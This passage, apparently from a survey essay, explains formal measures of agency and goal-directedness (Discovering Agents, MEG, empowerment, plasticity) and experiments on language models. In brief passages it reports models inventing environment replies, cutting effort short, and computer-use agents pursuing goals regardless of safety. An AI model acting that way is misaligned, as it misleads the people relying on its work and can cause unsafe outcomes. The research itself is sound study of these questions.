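Kenton and colleagues report two kinds of case in which the procedure goes wrong, both of which break the first assumption. In one, a person and a robot take turns acting, and both want the person's preferences to be satisfied. The person knows those preferences, but the robot has to infer them from what the person does. Terminal edges run from the shared utility to both policies, so the algorithm identifies a single agent as making all the decisions. Kenton and colleagues think that the graph of rules is still correct and that the error is in how the algorithm groups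 decisions into agents. They suggest that it could account for what a single decision-maker would remember between decisions, but they leave this to future work.

Merging agents that share a goal makes the count of agents unreliable for groups, though it is not entirely unreasonable, since a team with one goal has something in common with one agent. The algorithm would presumably report one agent if everyone in a firm cared only about its profit, and many if each person had a different aim, but it would not identify both the firm and the people in it in either case.

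The algorithm's other failure is that it misses agents whose choices affect their own utility only through someone else's policy. Take a teacher who gives a pupil a gold star at the end of a quiet day. Giving the star is no burden to her, and it comes too late to make that day quieter. She benefits from the rule that quiet days earn stars, because the pupil adapts to it. The algorithm tests her policy while holding the pupil's policy fixed, so how she hands out stars makes no difference to her utility. It would therefore identify the pupil as an agent but not the teacher. Promises and threats often work this way, so this gap is serious for anyone who wants to find agents in a market or negotiation.

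### The thermostat and its maker

Under this definition, a rock in a pipe is not an agent, however well it blocks the water, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. This clear answer is an advantage over tests that look only at behaviour.

The thermostat also fails this test. Suppose an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler. Below 19 degrees the thermostat still sends its "on" signal, which now makes the room colder, so it keeps sending the signal indefinitely. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that it is one when taken together with its creation process, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler.

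They take the same view of most systems that learn by trial and error. If the rules of go changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen go-playing network would keep playing the old game and lose. Training under the new rules would produce a network that tries to hold less territory. So the training process counts as an agent, but the finished network generally doesn't. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. A single bacterium, like the finished network, probably doesn't count as an agent. If sugar became poisonous, the bacterium would presumably keep swimming towards it, and it would take many generations of natural selection to change this behaviour.

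This definition may count too many things as agents. A carpenter who learned that his customers had grown taller would make taller chairs, so a chair together with its creation process also adapts. But this seems to show only that the carpenter is an agent. Applying the definition to the go network is more informative, because the training procedure adjusts the network without anyone working out what the new rules require. The definition still excludes the rock, because the forces that shaped it did not depend on the width of pipes.

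Zachary Kenton introduced the work on the Alignment Forum, where one reader objected that the procedure only works once somebody has divided the variables into ordinary ones and rules. Physical systems don't come with these labels. The reader doubted that there are right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or whether an ant joins a fight because it has some representation of saving its queen. The reader concluded that the definition makes it clearer how hard agents are to identify, but doesn't provide a full procedure for identifying them.

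A co-author agreed that the method relies on this division and pointed to an appendix that shows where it can come from. The appendix describes, in effect, a gambler who repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Each choice and payout belongs to one round. The machines' odds persist from round to round, and so does the gambler's policy for choosing, unless earlier payouts lead him to change it. Anyone who records the rounds can therefore separate the rules (the odds and the policy) from the events (the choices and payouts), and can see that the odds in early rounds influence the gambler's policy in later ones. This answer is good for situations that repeat but less helpful for one-off events, and another critic noted that people can change their whole policy in response to a single event.

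The co-author answered that evolution in other surroundings would have produced a different reflex. On this view, the reflex and the ant's readiness to fight get their agency from evolution, much as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers. The co-author also suggested a category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from whatever made them. Humans would qualify because we can adapt to a new environment without having to evolve again, but an ant probably would not quite qualify.

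These replies are consistent, but they make whether "the system" adapts depend on how long a period the experimenter allows for. A person's hand jerks away from a hot stove in a fraction of a second, the person learns over years which stoves to avoid, and the reflex itself changes only over many thousands of generations. It would be clearer to report what adapts, to which changes and by what process, instead of only whether the system adapts. The thermostat would then count as adapting by redesign and the go network as adapting by retraining, and nobody would need to decide whether a machine and its history form one object.

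Running the procedure on a real system would also be laborious, and often impossible. In the same discussion, Tom Everitt, another of Kenton's co-authors, replied that the main value of the work is conceptual clarification and that it is "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist. He later called this a little too strong. His considered view is that an experiment that somebody could run in principle still makes our thinking more rigorous. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it means that *Discovering Agents* mostly supplies a thought experiment, except in simulations, where the test is easy to run.

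### Can a frozen model adapt?

The language model with tools is harder to classify than the Go network, although its parameters are also frozen. Suppose a software update swaps two of its tools, so that "archive" now deletes a file and "delete" archives it. The model's instructions mention the change, and the model switches tools accordingly. On a strict reading, it has not adapted its policy, because the note is just another observation and the rule that turns observations into actions is the same as before.

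But the strict reading would also imply that people don't adapt. A person who reads the same note also switches tools, and we could describe her by one enormous fixed rule from everything she has ever experienced to what she does next. McGregor and colleagues' theorist, who knows a system's response to every possible series of inputs, would describe her this way. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because they usually adapt when suitably informed, and note that words are an easy way to inform them. If switching tools after reading a note counts as adapting for a person, it should count for a model too.

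The more relaxed reading also has a problem. Some thermostats have a switch marked "heat" and "cool", and reverse their rule when someone flips it. Such a device adapts to one change in the consequences of its actions, a change that its designer foresaw. It seems wrong to call it an agent for that reason alone, so agency presumably depends on how wide a range of changes a fixed policy can cope with.

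Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied what an agent needs in order to adapt to a very wide range of changes. They consider agents that adapt by applying what they have already learned, without retraining. The agent is told exactly how the world has changed and must act well at once. They prove that any agent that can do this for a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its surroundings.

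The proof works by offering the agent different changes and watching for the point at which it switches. Suppose that taking an umbrella is worth 0.7 to a walker whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. She should take it when the chance of rain is above 0.3. Now tell her that a machine will make it rain with probability m and otherwise leave the weather alone. If r is the natural chance of rain, the overall chance is m + (1 − m)r. A walker who starts taking the umbrella at m = 0.125 must be acting on a value of r that solves

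0.125 + 0.875r = 0.3,

which is r = 0.2. Her choices have revealed how likely she takes rain to be, and if she always chooses well, that is also how likely it really is.

We can infer what an agent knows about causes in the same way. Suppose the walker has a barometer. She should ignore the reading if she hears that somebody is holding the needle down, but reach for the umbrella if she hears that the air pressure itself has dropped. Someone who gets all such cases right must have learned, in some form, that air pressure affects both the needle and the rain.

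In the general result, each change sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it without regard to the others, with any probability. If the agent chooses optimally under all such changes, its policies determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. The only exceptions are very finely tuned environments. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the best by at most δ, its policies still determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt checked this on 1,000 random simulated environments. They also proved the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find good policies under all such changes.

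The theorem leaves a gap for the question of agency because it only covers tasks in which the agent's decision does not influence its surroundings. For example, carrying an umbrella does not cause rain, and sorting patients by risk does not make them ill. The theorem does not apply to the mouse, which gets its cheese by moving, or to a model that deletes files. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. They also assume that the agent is told what has changed. An agent that has to work out the change for itself has a harder task, so it needs at least as much knowledge. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how such an agent could plan by tracking the probability of each possible change alongside its beliefs about the current state of the world.

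In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do affect the world. The way the world works stays the same, and the goals vary. The agent receives a goal with several steps, or a choice between such goals, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. The agent counts as general if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

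The proof again relies on a switching point. Suppose the mouse can return to the middle square as often as it likes, and that over 100 attempts to go right it must choose between two goals, ending up on the right at most r times or more than r times. With p = 0.75, the typical number of successes is 75. A competent mouse will therefore choose "more than r" when r is 50 and "at most r" when r is 90, switching at around 75. An observer who sees where the mouse switches can infer that p is about 0.75 without testing the ice.

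For any action in any state, let P be the true probability of a given result and P̂ the estimate that an observer can extract from the policy. The theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.02 for goals of depth 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it does reasonably well compared with the best possible agent at long enough tasks. Rare events are an exception, because the agent can get them wrong and still do reasonably well.

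Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only cares about the immediate result of its next action, nobody can extract any information from its policy about how likely its actions are to work, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and it will choose that action whether it works 90 percent of the time or 30 percent.

They also tried the method on a simulated agent in a random world with 20 states and five possible actions. The agent failed completely at some goals no matter how much training it had, so it never met the conditions of the theorem. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings,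 and shows that somewhat less general agents already contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

A much older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, supposedly showed that anything able to control a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues explain that it establishes only that the controller's policy is deterministic, and that a controller that does the same thing in every state would satisfy it. Their own theorem is more demanding. It also avoids the problem that goals and beliefs can be attributed to anything, because the extracted model must be correct about the world.

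Frozen parameters don't, in principle, prevent a model from being an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, since a fixed policy can contain everything needed to work out what to do when circumstances change. This doesn't show that the policy uses that information. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that a model exists within the policy, and they don't claim that the agent plans with it.

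Skill at new goals also doesn't guarantee skill in a changed world. Richens and colleagues give the example of two features that always change together, where one causes the other. An agent can plan well for any goal if it knows which combinations of the features follow from which actions, even if it doesn't know which feature is the cause. It would go wrong only if somebody changed one of them directly. Adapting to a changed world therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

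Whether a particular language model adapts therefore has to be tested by experiment. An experimenter could swap the model's tools, alter what they do, or reverse the effects of its commands, tell it about each change, and count how often it adjusts correctly. She should include changes that are unlikely to appear in its training data, because otherwise the model might resemble the thermostat with the extra switch. The experiment can't be run on the go network, because its only input is the board position and it has no way to detect that the rules have changed.

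## Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Counting how often a model adjusts correctly gives a number, which suits many of these cases better than a yes or no. A mouse that reaches the cheese nine times in ten seems less single-minded than one that always reaches it, but more so than one that wanders about. Goal-directedness, in this sense, is the degree to which pursuing a given goal explains a system's behaviour.

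MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a formula in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They kept Dennett's criterion of predictive success. They wanted to avoid dividing variables into rules and ordinary variables, as *Discovering Agents* must, because whether a situation contains an agent can then depend on how somebody draws it.

### From a goal to a prediction

We can know that a mouse wants cheese without knowing how good the mouse is at getting it. For each goal, MacDermott and colleagues therefore make one prediction for every level of success and keep the most accurate. They call the resulting measure **maximum entropy goal-directedness** (MEG).

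Take the mouse on the ice, for which going right is worth 0.7 and going left 0.3. If it goes right with probability r, its expected utility is 0.3 + 0.4r, so it can attain any level from 0.3 to 0.7. For each level, the observer finds the most random policy that reaches it, which is the one with the highest entropy. This policy assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. With two options, only one value of r reaches each level. With more options, many policies may reach the same level, and for a single decision the most random of them always has the form

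π_β(action) ∝ e^(β × expected utility of the action).

β represents competence. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. A negative β describes a system that avoids the goal.

The score is the advantage of the best of these predictions over uniform guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_D ( log₂ π_β(D | what the system observes) − log₂(1/n_D) ) ].

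The sum runs over the system's decisions D, n_D is the number of options at D, and E_π is an average over what the system actually does.

For a mouse that always goes right, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. A uniform guess gives it 1/2, whose logarithm is −1, so the mouse scores 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. If the mouse goes right nine times in ten, the best prediction is a policy that does the same, and its average logarithm is

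0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = −0.47.

The score is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A mouse that chooses at random, with equal odds, scores 0, because nothing predicts its choice better than a uniform guess.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that observes which side the cheese is on and heads for it 80 percent of the time. They score this mouse at 0.19 and a mouse that always heads for the cheese at 0.69. The scores are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One bit is 0.69 nats, so the scores equal 0.28 bits and 1 bit.

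With two options, the score depends only on how predictable the mouse is, as long as its choice affects the goal. Adding a third option shows that MEG measures more than predictability. Suppose the mouse can also stay in the middle, where there is never cheese. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it always takes the second-best option. No value of β makes that option much more likely than one in three, so the mouse scores about 0.01 bits out of a possible 1.58.

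The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. For example, thirty moves with four options each can yield up to 60 bits. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, which makes the score hard to use for comparing systems that face different tasks.

### When nobody knows the goal

Often an observer has only a vague idea of the goal. She might suspect a recommender system of influencing its users' preferences, for example, without knowing in which direction. She can then name the variables it might care about and take the highest score over a whole class 𝒰 of utility functions that depend on them:

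MEG_𝒰(π) = max over U in 𝒰 of MEG_U(π).

If the variable is whether the mouse gets cheese, only three utility functions matter. The mouse may want cheese, want to avoid it, or not care. Doubling the utilities makes no difference, because halving β cancels it out.

This restriction to named variables also deals with utility functions tailored to a particular policy. Orseau and colleagues penalise such functions for their length, while MacDermott and colleagues leave the system's own actions out of the variables, because including them would give any fixed policy the maximum score. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little.

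Both versions of the measure were tested in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind pushes it an extra square upwards 30% of the time. The goal was enlarged from one square to four, and an optimal policy was scored each time.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual goal | Best score found for any goal |
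|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual goal mostly falls as the goal gets larger. More policies do well at an easy goal, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. But the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewards only those squares still predicts it well. In the top row, the score for any goal is lower than the score for the actual one, although it should be at least as high. This is presumably because the search, which adjusts a small neural network step by step, guarantees only a lower bound.

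Random slips sharply reduce the score. All four optimal policies score above 16, but a policy that moves at random a tenth of the time scores only 2.4 for the actual goal, and one that does so half the time scores 0.2. This is probably because the predictions make serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, whereas random slips are just as common beside the cliff as anywhere else.

### Accidents and mistakes

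A clockwork mouse that always turns right scores the full bit on the ice, the same as a mouse that has learned where the cheese is. So a fixed policy that is optimal by accident can get the highest possible score.

Varying the conditions helps distinguish systems that pursue a goal from those that only appear to. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so a clockwork mouse heads towards it half the time. No value of β predicts the mouse's behaviour better than a coin toss, so it scores 0. But this only works for conditions that occur during measurement. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that an apparent goal may predict behaviour well in familiar conditions and fail elsewhere. They suggest computing MEG under interventions like those in *Discovering Agents*. This seems the right remedy, but they leave it to future work.

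The choice of variables matters just as much. A thermostat scores about 1 bit for each reading outside its band, because it always sets its switch to the position that brings the temperature back. The rock in the drainpipe scores zero if it has no options, but it scores 1 bit for keeping the field flooded if the observer counts "roll away" as an option. A low score can also mislead, because the observer may have left out the variable that the system's goal concerns.

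Reversing the sign of the goal doesn't change the score either. A mouse that always flees the cheese scores 1 bit for the goal of reaching it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that policies that do worse than chance can be given negative scores instead.

MEG also doesn't separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a goal only through some intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the goal. A mouse that gets cheese by reaching a certain square therefore scores at least as high for pursuing the square as for pursuing the cheese. This helps when looking for evidence of long-term plans, because a system that pursues an outcome next week must score at least as high for the intermediate variables tomorrow. However, it loses the distinction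 between ends and means, which Kenton and colleagues draw by cutting a variable off from its effects.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so it scores 0 however hard it searches. This is a weakness in the formula, which depends on how the world is and doesn't account for what the mouse believes about it.

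Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that anyone can distinguish wanting to win a tennis match from wanting to win it by a certain margin. MEG partly addresses this doubt, because an observer can score both goals and compare them if she has recorded some situations in which they require different play.

### Comparison with policies trained on random rewards

Computing MEG requires finding good policies for every candidate goal, which is feasible on a grid of 40 squares but probably not in a game like Go. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) replaced the calculation with a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into two groups.

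One group contains policies that pick an arbitrary action for each situation. The other contains policies that are good at collecting rewards, where the rewards themselves are random numbers attached to the states of the environment or to the steps between them. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | good at random rewards) / P(π | arbitrary).

If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives a probability p that a policy π comes from the group that is good at collecting rewards, then G(π) = p / (1 − p). A policy with p = 0.9 scores 9, and one with p = 0.5, which is equally likely to have come from either group, scores 1. The measure doesn't require specifying a goal, because a policy scores highly if it would be good for many different goals. In another version, only a few states or steps carry a reward, so a good policy has to look further ahead.

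Xu and Rivera first generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each. The best clue to a policy's origin was how often it chose to stay where it was. Policies that were good at collecting rewards stayed less often and tended to move to states from which they could reach more places.

The method did less well in a game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The classifiers could distinguish policies trained on rewards everywhere from policies trained on rewards in a few places. But when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each of several policies trained to do the taxi's normal job, so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings hardly changed. When they replaced about half of the actions that left the taxi standing still with actions that moved it, the ratings went up. The classifiers had apparently learned to detect how much the taxi moves, which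 is a poor measure of whether it is pursuing a goal. Xu and Rivera describe these tests as inconclusive and point out that there is no agreed set of goal-directed policies to check against.

They also tried an older language model, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They trained some copies on every token (a word or part of one) in a set of maths problems and others on a single random token per problem, as a rough equivalent of rare rewards. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could distinguish the two groups on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per problem in between. The two kinds of training evidently affect internal activity differently, but it is not obvious why a model trained on one token per problem should have more of a goal than a model trained on all of them.

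Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such traces reveal goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier given the raw parameters did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for it to have a recognisable signature. This result is compatible with Xu and Rivera's, because they used the internal activity of copies of one model, not the parameters of separately trained networks.

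### Ability and effort in language models

A mouse that misses the cheese half the time may not care about it, or it may have a blocked nose. MEG gives both mice the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the capabilities it has to achieve a given goal:

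GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

The models in the experiment handled simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce that to 2.5 percent, so measuring repeatedly helped with the task.

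Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model could measure by asking it separately for the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulated someone who makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. With four blocks, a random pair is 15 centimetres high on average and the best pair is 17. If the simulated towers average 16.8 centimetres and the model's own towers average 16.2, the model scores (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

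Another task was to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. A final task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. For each task, Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills separately and worked out what a model could achieve by using all of them.

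Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks from three to five. The models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all eight. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before they answer, but these often made up the environment's replies, so the results don't cover the kind of model that most agents now use.

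Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, even with at most five blocks to handle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any.

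These scores differ from ordinary performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and in a similar order in a test of persistence, in which a half-built tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Encouragement made only a modest difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its measuring skill allowed.

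The method depends on models doing their best in the separate tests. A model that was equally careless in those tests and in the full task would appear to have little ability and full commitment. Everitt and colleagues also assume that short tasks require less commitment than long ones, which is plausible and supported by the drop in measurements. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that scores low because it stops measuring early may be balancing accuracy against speed, as people do, rather than lacking commitment. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, not any others the model may have.

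Too much commitment to a goal can also be a problem. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested models that operate a computer and found that they showed "blind goal-directedness" in 80.8 percent of cases on average, meaning they pursued a goal regardless of whether doing so was feasible, safe or reliable. The benchmark was built around this behaviour, so the figure doesn't measure how common it is in everyday use. But the results separate a model's pursuit of a goal from its ability to achieve it. Two small, now outdated models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 11B, showed the behaviour in 84.4 and 88.8 percent of cases, but looked safe because they were only able to complete the undesirable task in 21.1 and 17.7 percent.

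### What the model takes its surroundings to be

A system may also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings, like the mouse that looks for cheese that isn't there. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to detect such mistakes by examining a model's internal representations. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that is far less capable than the best current ones. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and had to move to a goal square.

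The model's behaviour looked fairly goal-directed. It chose an optimal move 97 percent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 percent of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal.

With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest it had learned from games that keys are worth having. Everitt and colleagues' score would count this behaviour only as a lack of commitment to the goal in the prompt, although it looks more like the pursuit of a second goal.

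To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The network identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and put the goal in roughly the right place. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers attribute these errors to a faulty map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

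The idea is good, but that figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to the goal, so even on a badly wrong map, many of its mistakes would count as good moves by chance. Overall, the model's moves agreed with the reconstructed map 82.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than with the real grid, at about 87 percent. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having to pick a single goal square when the model's map is blurred, and the agreement improved when they allowed several candidates.

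They also altered the internal activity to see whether the model would move differently. It did only when they changed every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read off the map had no effect, so the model may not use that information to choose its moves.

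## Agency as information flow between a system and its world

Most measures of goal-directedness depend on which goals the observer thinks to test. Some researchers avoid this by leaving goals out and measuring how much information passes between a system and its surroundings. They could apply such a measure to a bacterium without deciding whether it has any goals, such as finding sugar.

### Empowerment

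Chimpanzees compete for status, people compete for money, and good players of the board game Othello prefer positions that leave them many moves. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, argue that more options are useful in all these cases, whatever one later does with them. They measure options by **empowerment**, the most information that a system's actions can carry into its own later observations:

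E = max_{p(a)} I(A; S).

A is a series of actions over a fixed number of steps, S is what the system senses afterwards, and the maximum is taken over every probability distribution p(a) for choosing the actions. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a communication channel, and here the system is both sender and receiver, with the world as the channel.

Take the mouse on the ice, which ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and suppose that it can see where it ends up. It gets the most information through by choosing each side equally often. Its position then has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows its choice is still uncertain by H(0.25) = 0.81 bits, so

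E = 1 − H(0.25) = 0.19 bits.

The cheese doesn't appear in this calculation, so moving it doesn't change the result. Neither does reversing the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, because a position that is usually the opposite of the choice is as informative as one that usually matches it. The result depends more on what the mouse can sense. The last column below is for a blind mouse that only notices whether it is eating cheese.

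| Mouse goes where it chose (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Empowerment if it sees its position | Empowerment if it only tastes cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.53 |

Empowerment also doesn't depend on what the mouse does. If it goes right nine times in ten, its choices carry only 0.07 bits into its position, and if it always goes right they carry none, because a choice that never varies contains no information. Its empowerment is 0.19 bits in both cases. The mouse that always goes right gets the full score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. Empowerment therefore measures the power to affect things, and a system can have a lot of it without pursuing a goal.

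Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a general-purpose goal for animals and robots, not as a test of agency. They summarise the goal as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits. A fixed box in the way lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, it can also choose where the box ends up, which raises its empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, but only if it can sense the box. Being killed by a predator would reduce its empowerment to zero if, as Klyubin and colleagues suggest, all actions are treated as having the same effect once the agent is dead.

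To calculate empowerment, an observer needs to know how likely each observation is after each possible series of actions, including those the system never performs. With five actions to choose from at each of five steps, there are 3,125 possible series. A recording of the system's behavior would be enough only if the system happened to try every series, for reasons unrelated to the state of the world. A thermostat never runs the heater in a hot room, so the observer has to override the switch to find out what would happen if it did.

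The thermostat has an empowerment of 1 bit if its only choice is whether to heat the room for the next hour and the reading afterwards always reveals which it did. Replacing its rule with a coin toss wouldn't change this. The go-playing network can put its first stone on any of 361 points and will see the stone there on its next turn, so its empowerment is about 8.5 bits. A beginner who doesn't know the rules for winning has the same empowerment. The rock has zero empowerment because it has no actions to choose from.

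### Plasticity

A system that affects its surroundings but never responds to them is an unlikely agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, therefore add a measure for the opposite direction. Plasticity is how much a system's observations influence its later actions:

plasticity = max_{e ∈ 𝓔} Σ_i I(O_{<i}; A_i | A_{<i}).

For each action A_i, the formula measures how much information the earlier observations O_{<i} give about it beyond what the earlier actions A_{<i} already give. It adds these amounts over time and takes the highest total over a set 𝓔 of environments. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this sum includes only the flow from observation to action. Abel and colleagues extended an existing quantity, directed information, to work for any two stretches of time. An observer can use it to measure, for example, how much the first week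 of a system's life influences its behaviour in its third week.

A system has no plasticity if its actions depend only on how much time has passed or on what it did before, as with a clockwork mouse that always turns right. A thermostat has some plasticity. If each hour the weather is equally likely to make the room too cold or too hot, each reading contributes 1 bit, because it determines the position of the switch.

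Abel and colleagues point out that an agent and its environment are mathematically interchangeable, since each takes in one series of signals and sends out another. A system's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, the influence of Alice's bets on Bob is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

The two quantities also limit each other. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, so the mouse keeps receiving new information but controls nothing. In the last room the mouse completely controls the light and can't learn anything from it. The rooms in between mix the two. They prove that the sum of the two quantities over the same period has an upper limit, which is about one bit per step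 if there are two possible actions and two possible observations. A system can therefore alternate between learning and control, but it can't maximize both at once.

They tentatively suggest that a system is an agent if and only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. This gives sensible answers in some simple cases. A barometer needle responds to air pressure but does nothing that it could later sense, and a music box plays its tune whatever happens around it, so neither counts as an agent.

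The thermostat is harder to classify, because empowerment can mean two things. The mouse's 0.19 bits measure its potential empowerment, which covers everything it could do. Abel and colleagues also use realised empowerment, which covers only the policy a system actually has. This is zero for a thermostat with a fixed rule, because its past readings determine every position of its switch, so knowing those positions as well doesn't help predict the next reading. Realised empowerment can't be what anyone means by agency, because it excludes a reliable thermostat but counts a faulty one as an agent if its switch sometimes sticks at random.

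The potential figure avoids this problem, but it depends on the heater and the room, not on the thermostat's rule. The realised figures also make the criterion symmetrical, so whenever the faulty thermostat counts as an agent relative to the room, the room counts as an agent relative to the thermostat. Having both kinds of influence is probably necessary for agency, but we can infer very little from it about which side of an exchange is pursuing something.

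The frozen go network has plasticity, because its moves depend on the board. However, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers normally use the word for the capacity to learn, which the frozen network has lost. Abel and colleagues mention a variant that measures how much observations influence a system's policy instead of its actions, and by that measure the frozen network and the thermostat both score zero.

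The original measure can also give zero for the network. If its opponent is completely deterministic, the opponent's replies follow from the network's own moves and so add no information to them. Abel and colleagues prove that the measure is zero for any system in a deterministic environment. They reason that a system can't react to differences in outcomes if only one outcome is possible. An experimenter can avoid this by intervening, for instance by making the opponent choose some moves at random. Without intervening, a long recording of both series would be enough in principle, though Abel and colleagues leave efficient methods of estimating plasticity to future work.

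### Informational autonomy

The room's temperature follows from the weather and the heater, while an animal's next move seems to depend largely on the animal. Nils Bertschinger and his colleagues tried to capture this difference in *Autonomy* (2008). They measure how much a system's present state reveals about its next one to somebody who already knows what has been happening around it. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes their measure as

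A_m = H(V_t | E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m}) − H(V_t | V_{t−1}, E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m}),

where V_t is the state of the system at time t and E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m} are the last m states of its environment. The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the system if she knows only its environment. The second is the uncertainty that remains once she also knows the system's previous state.

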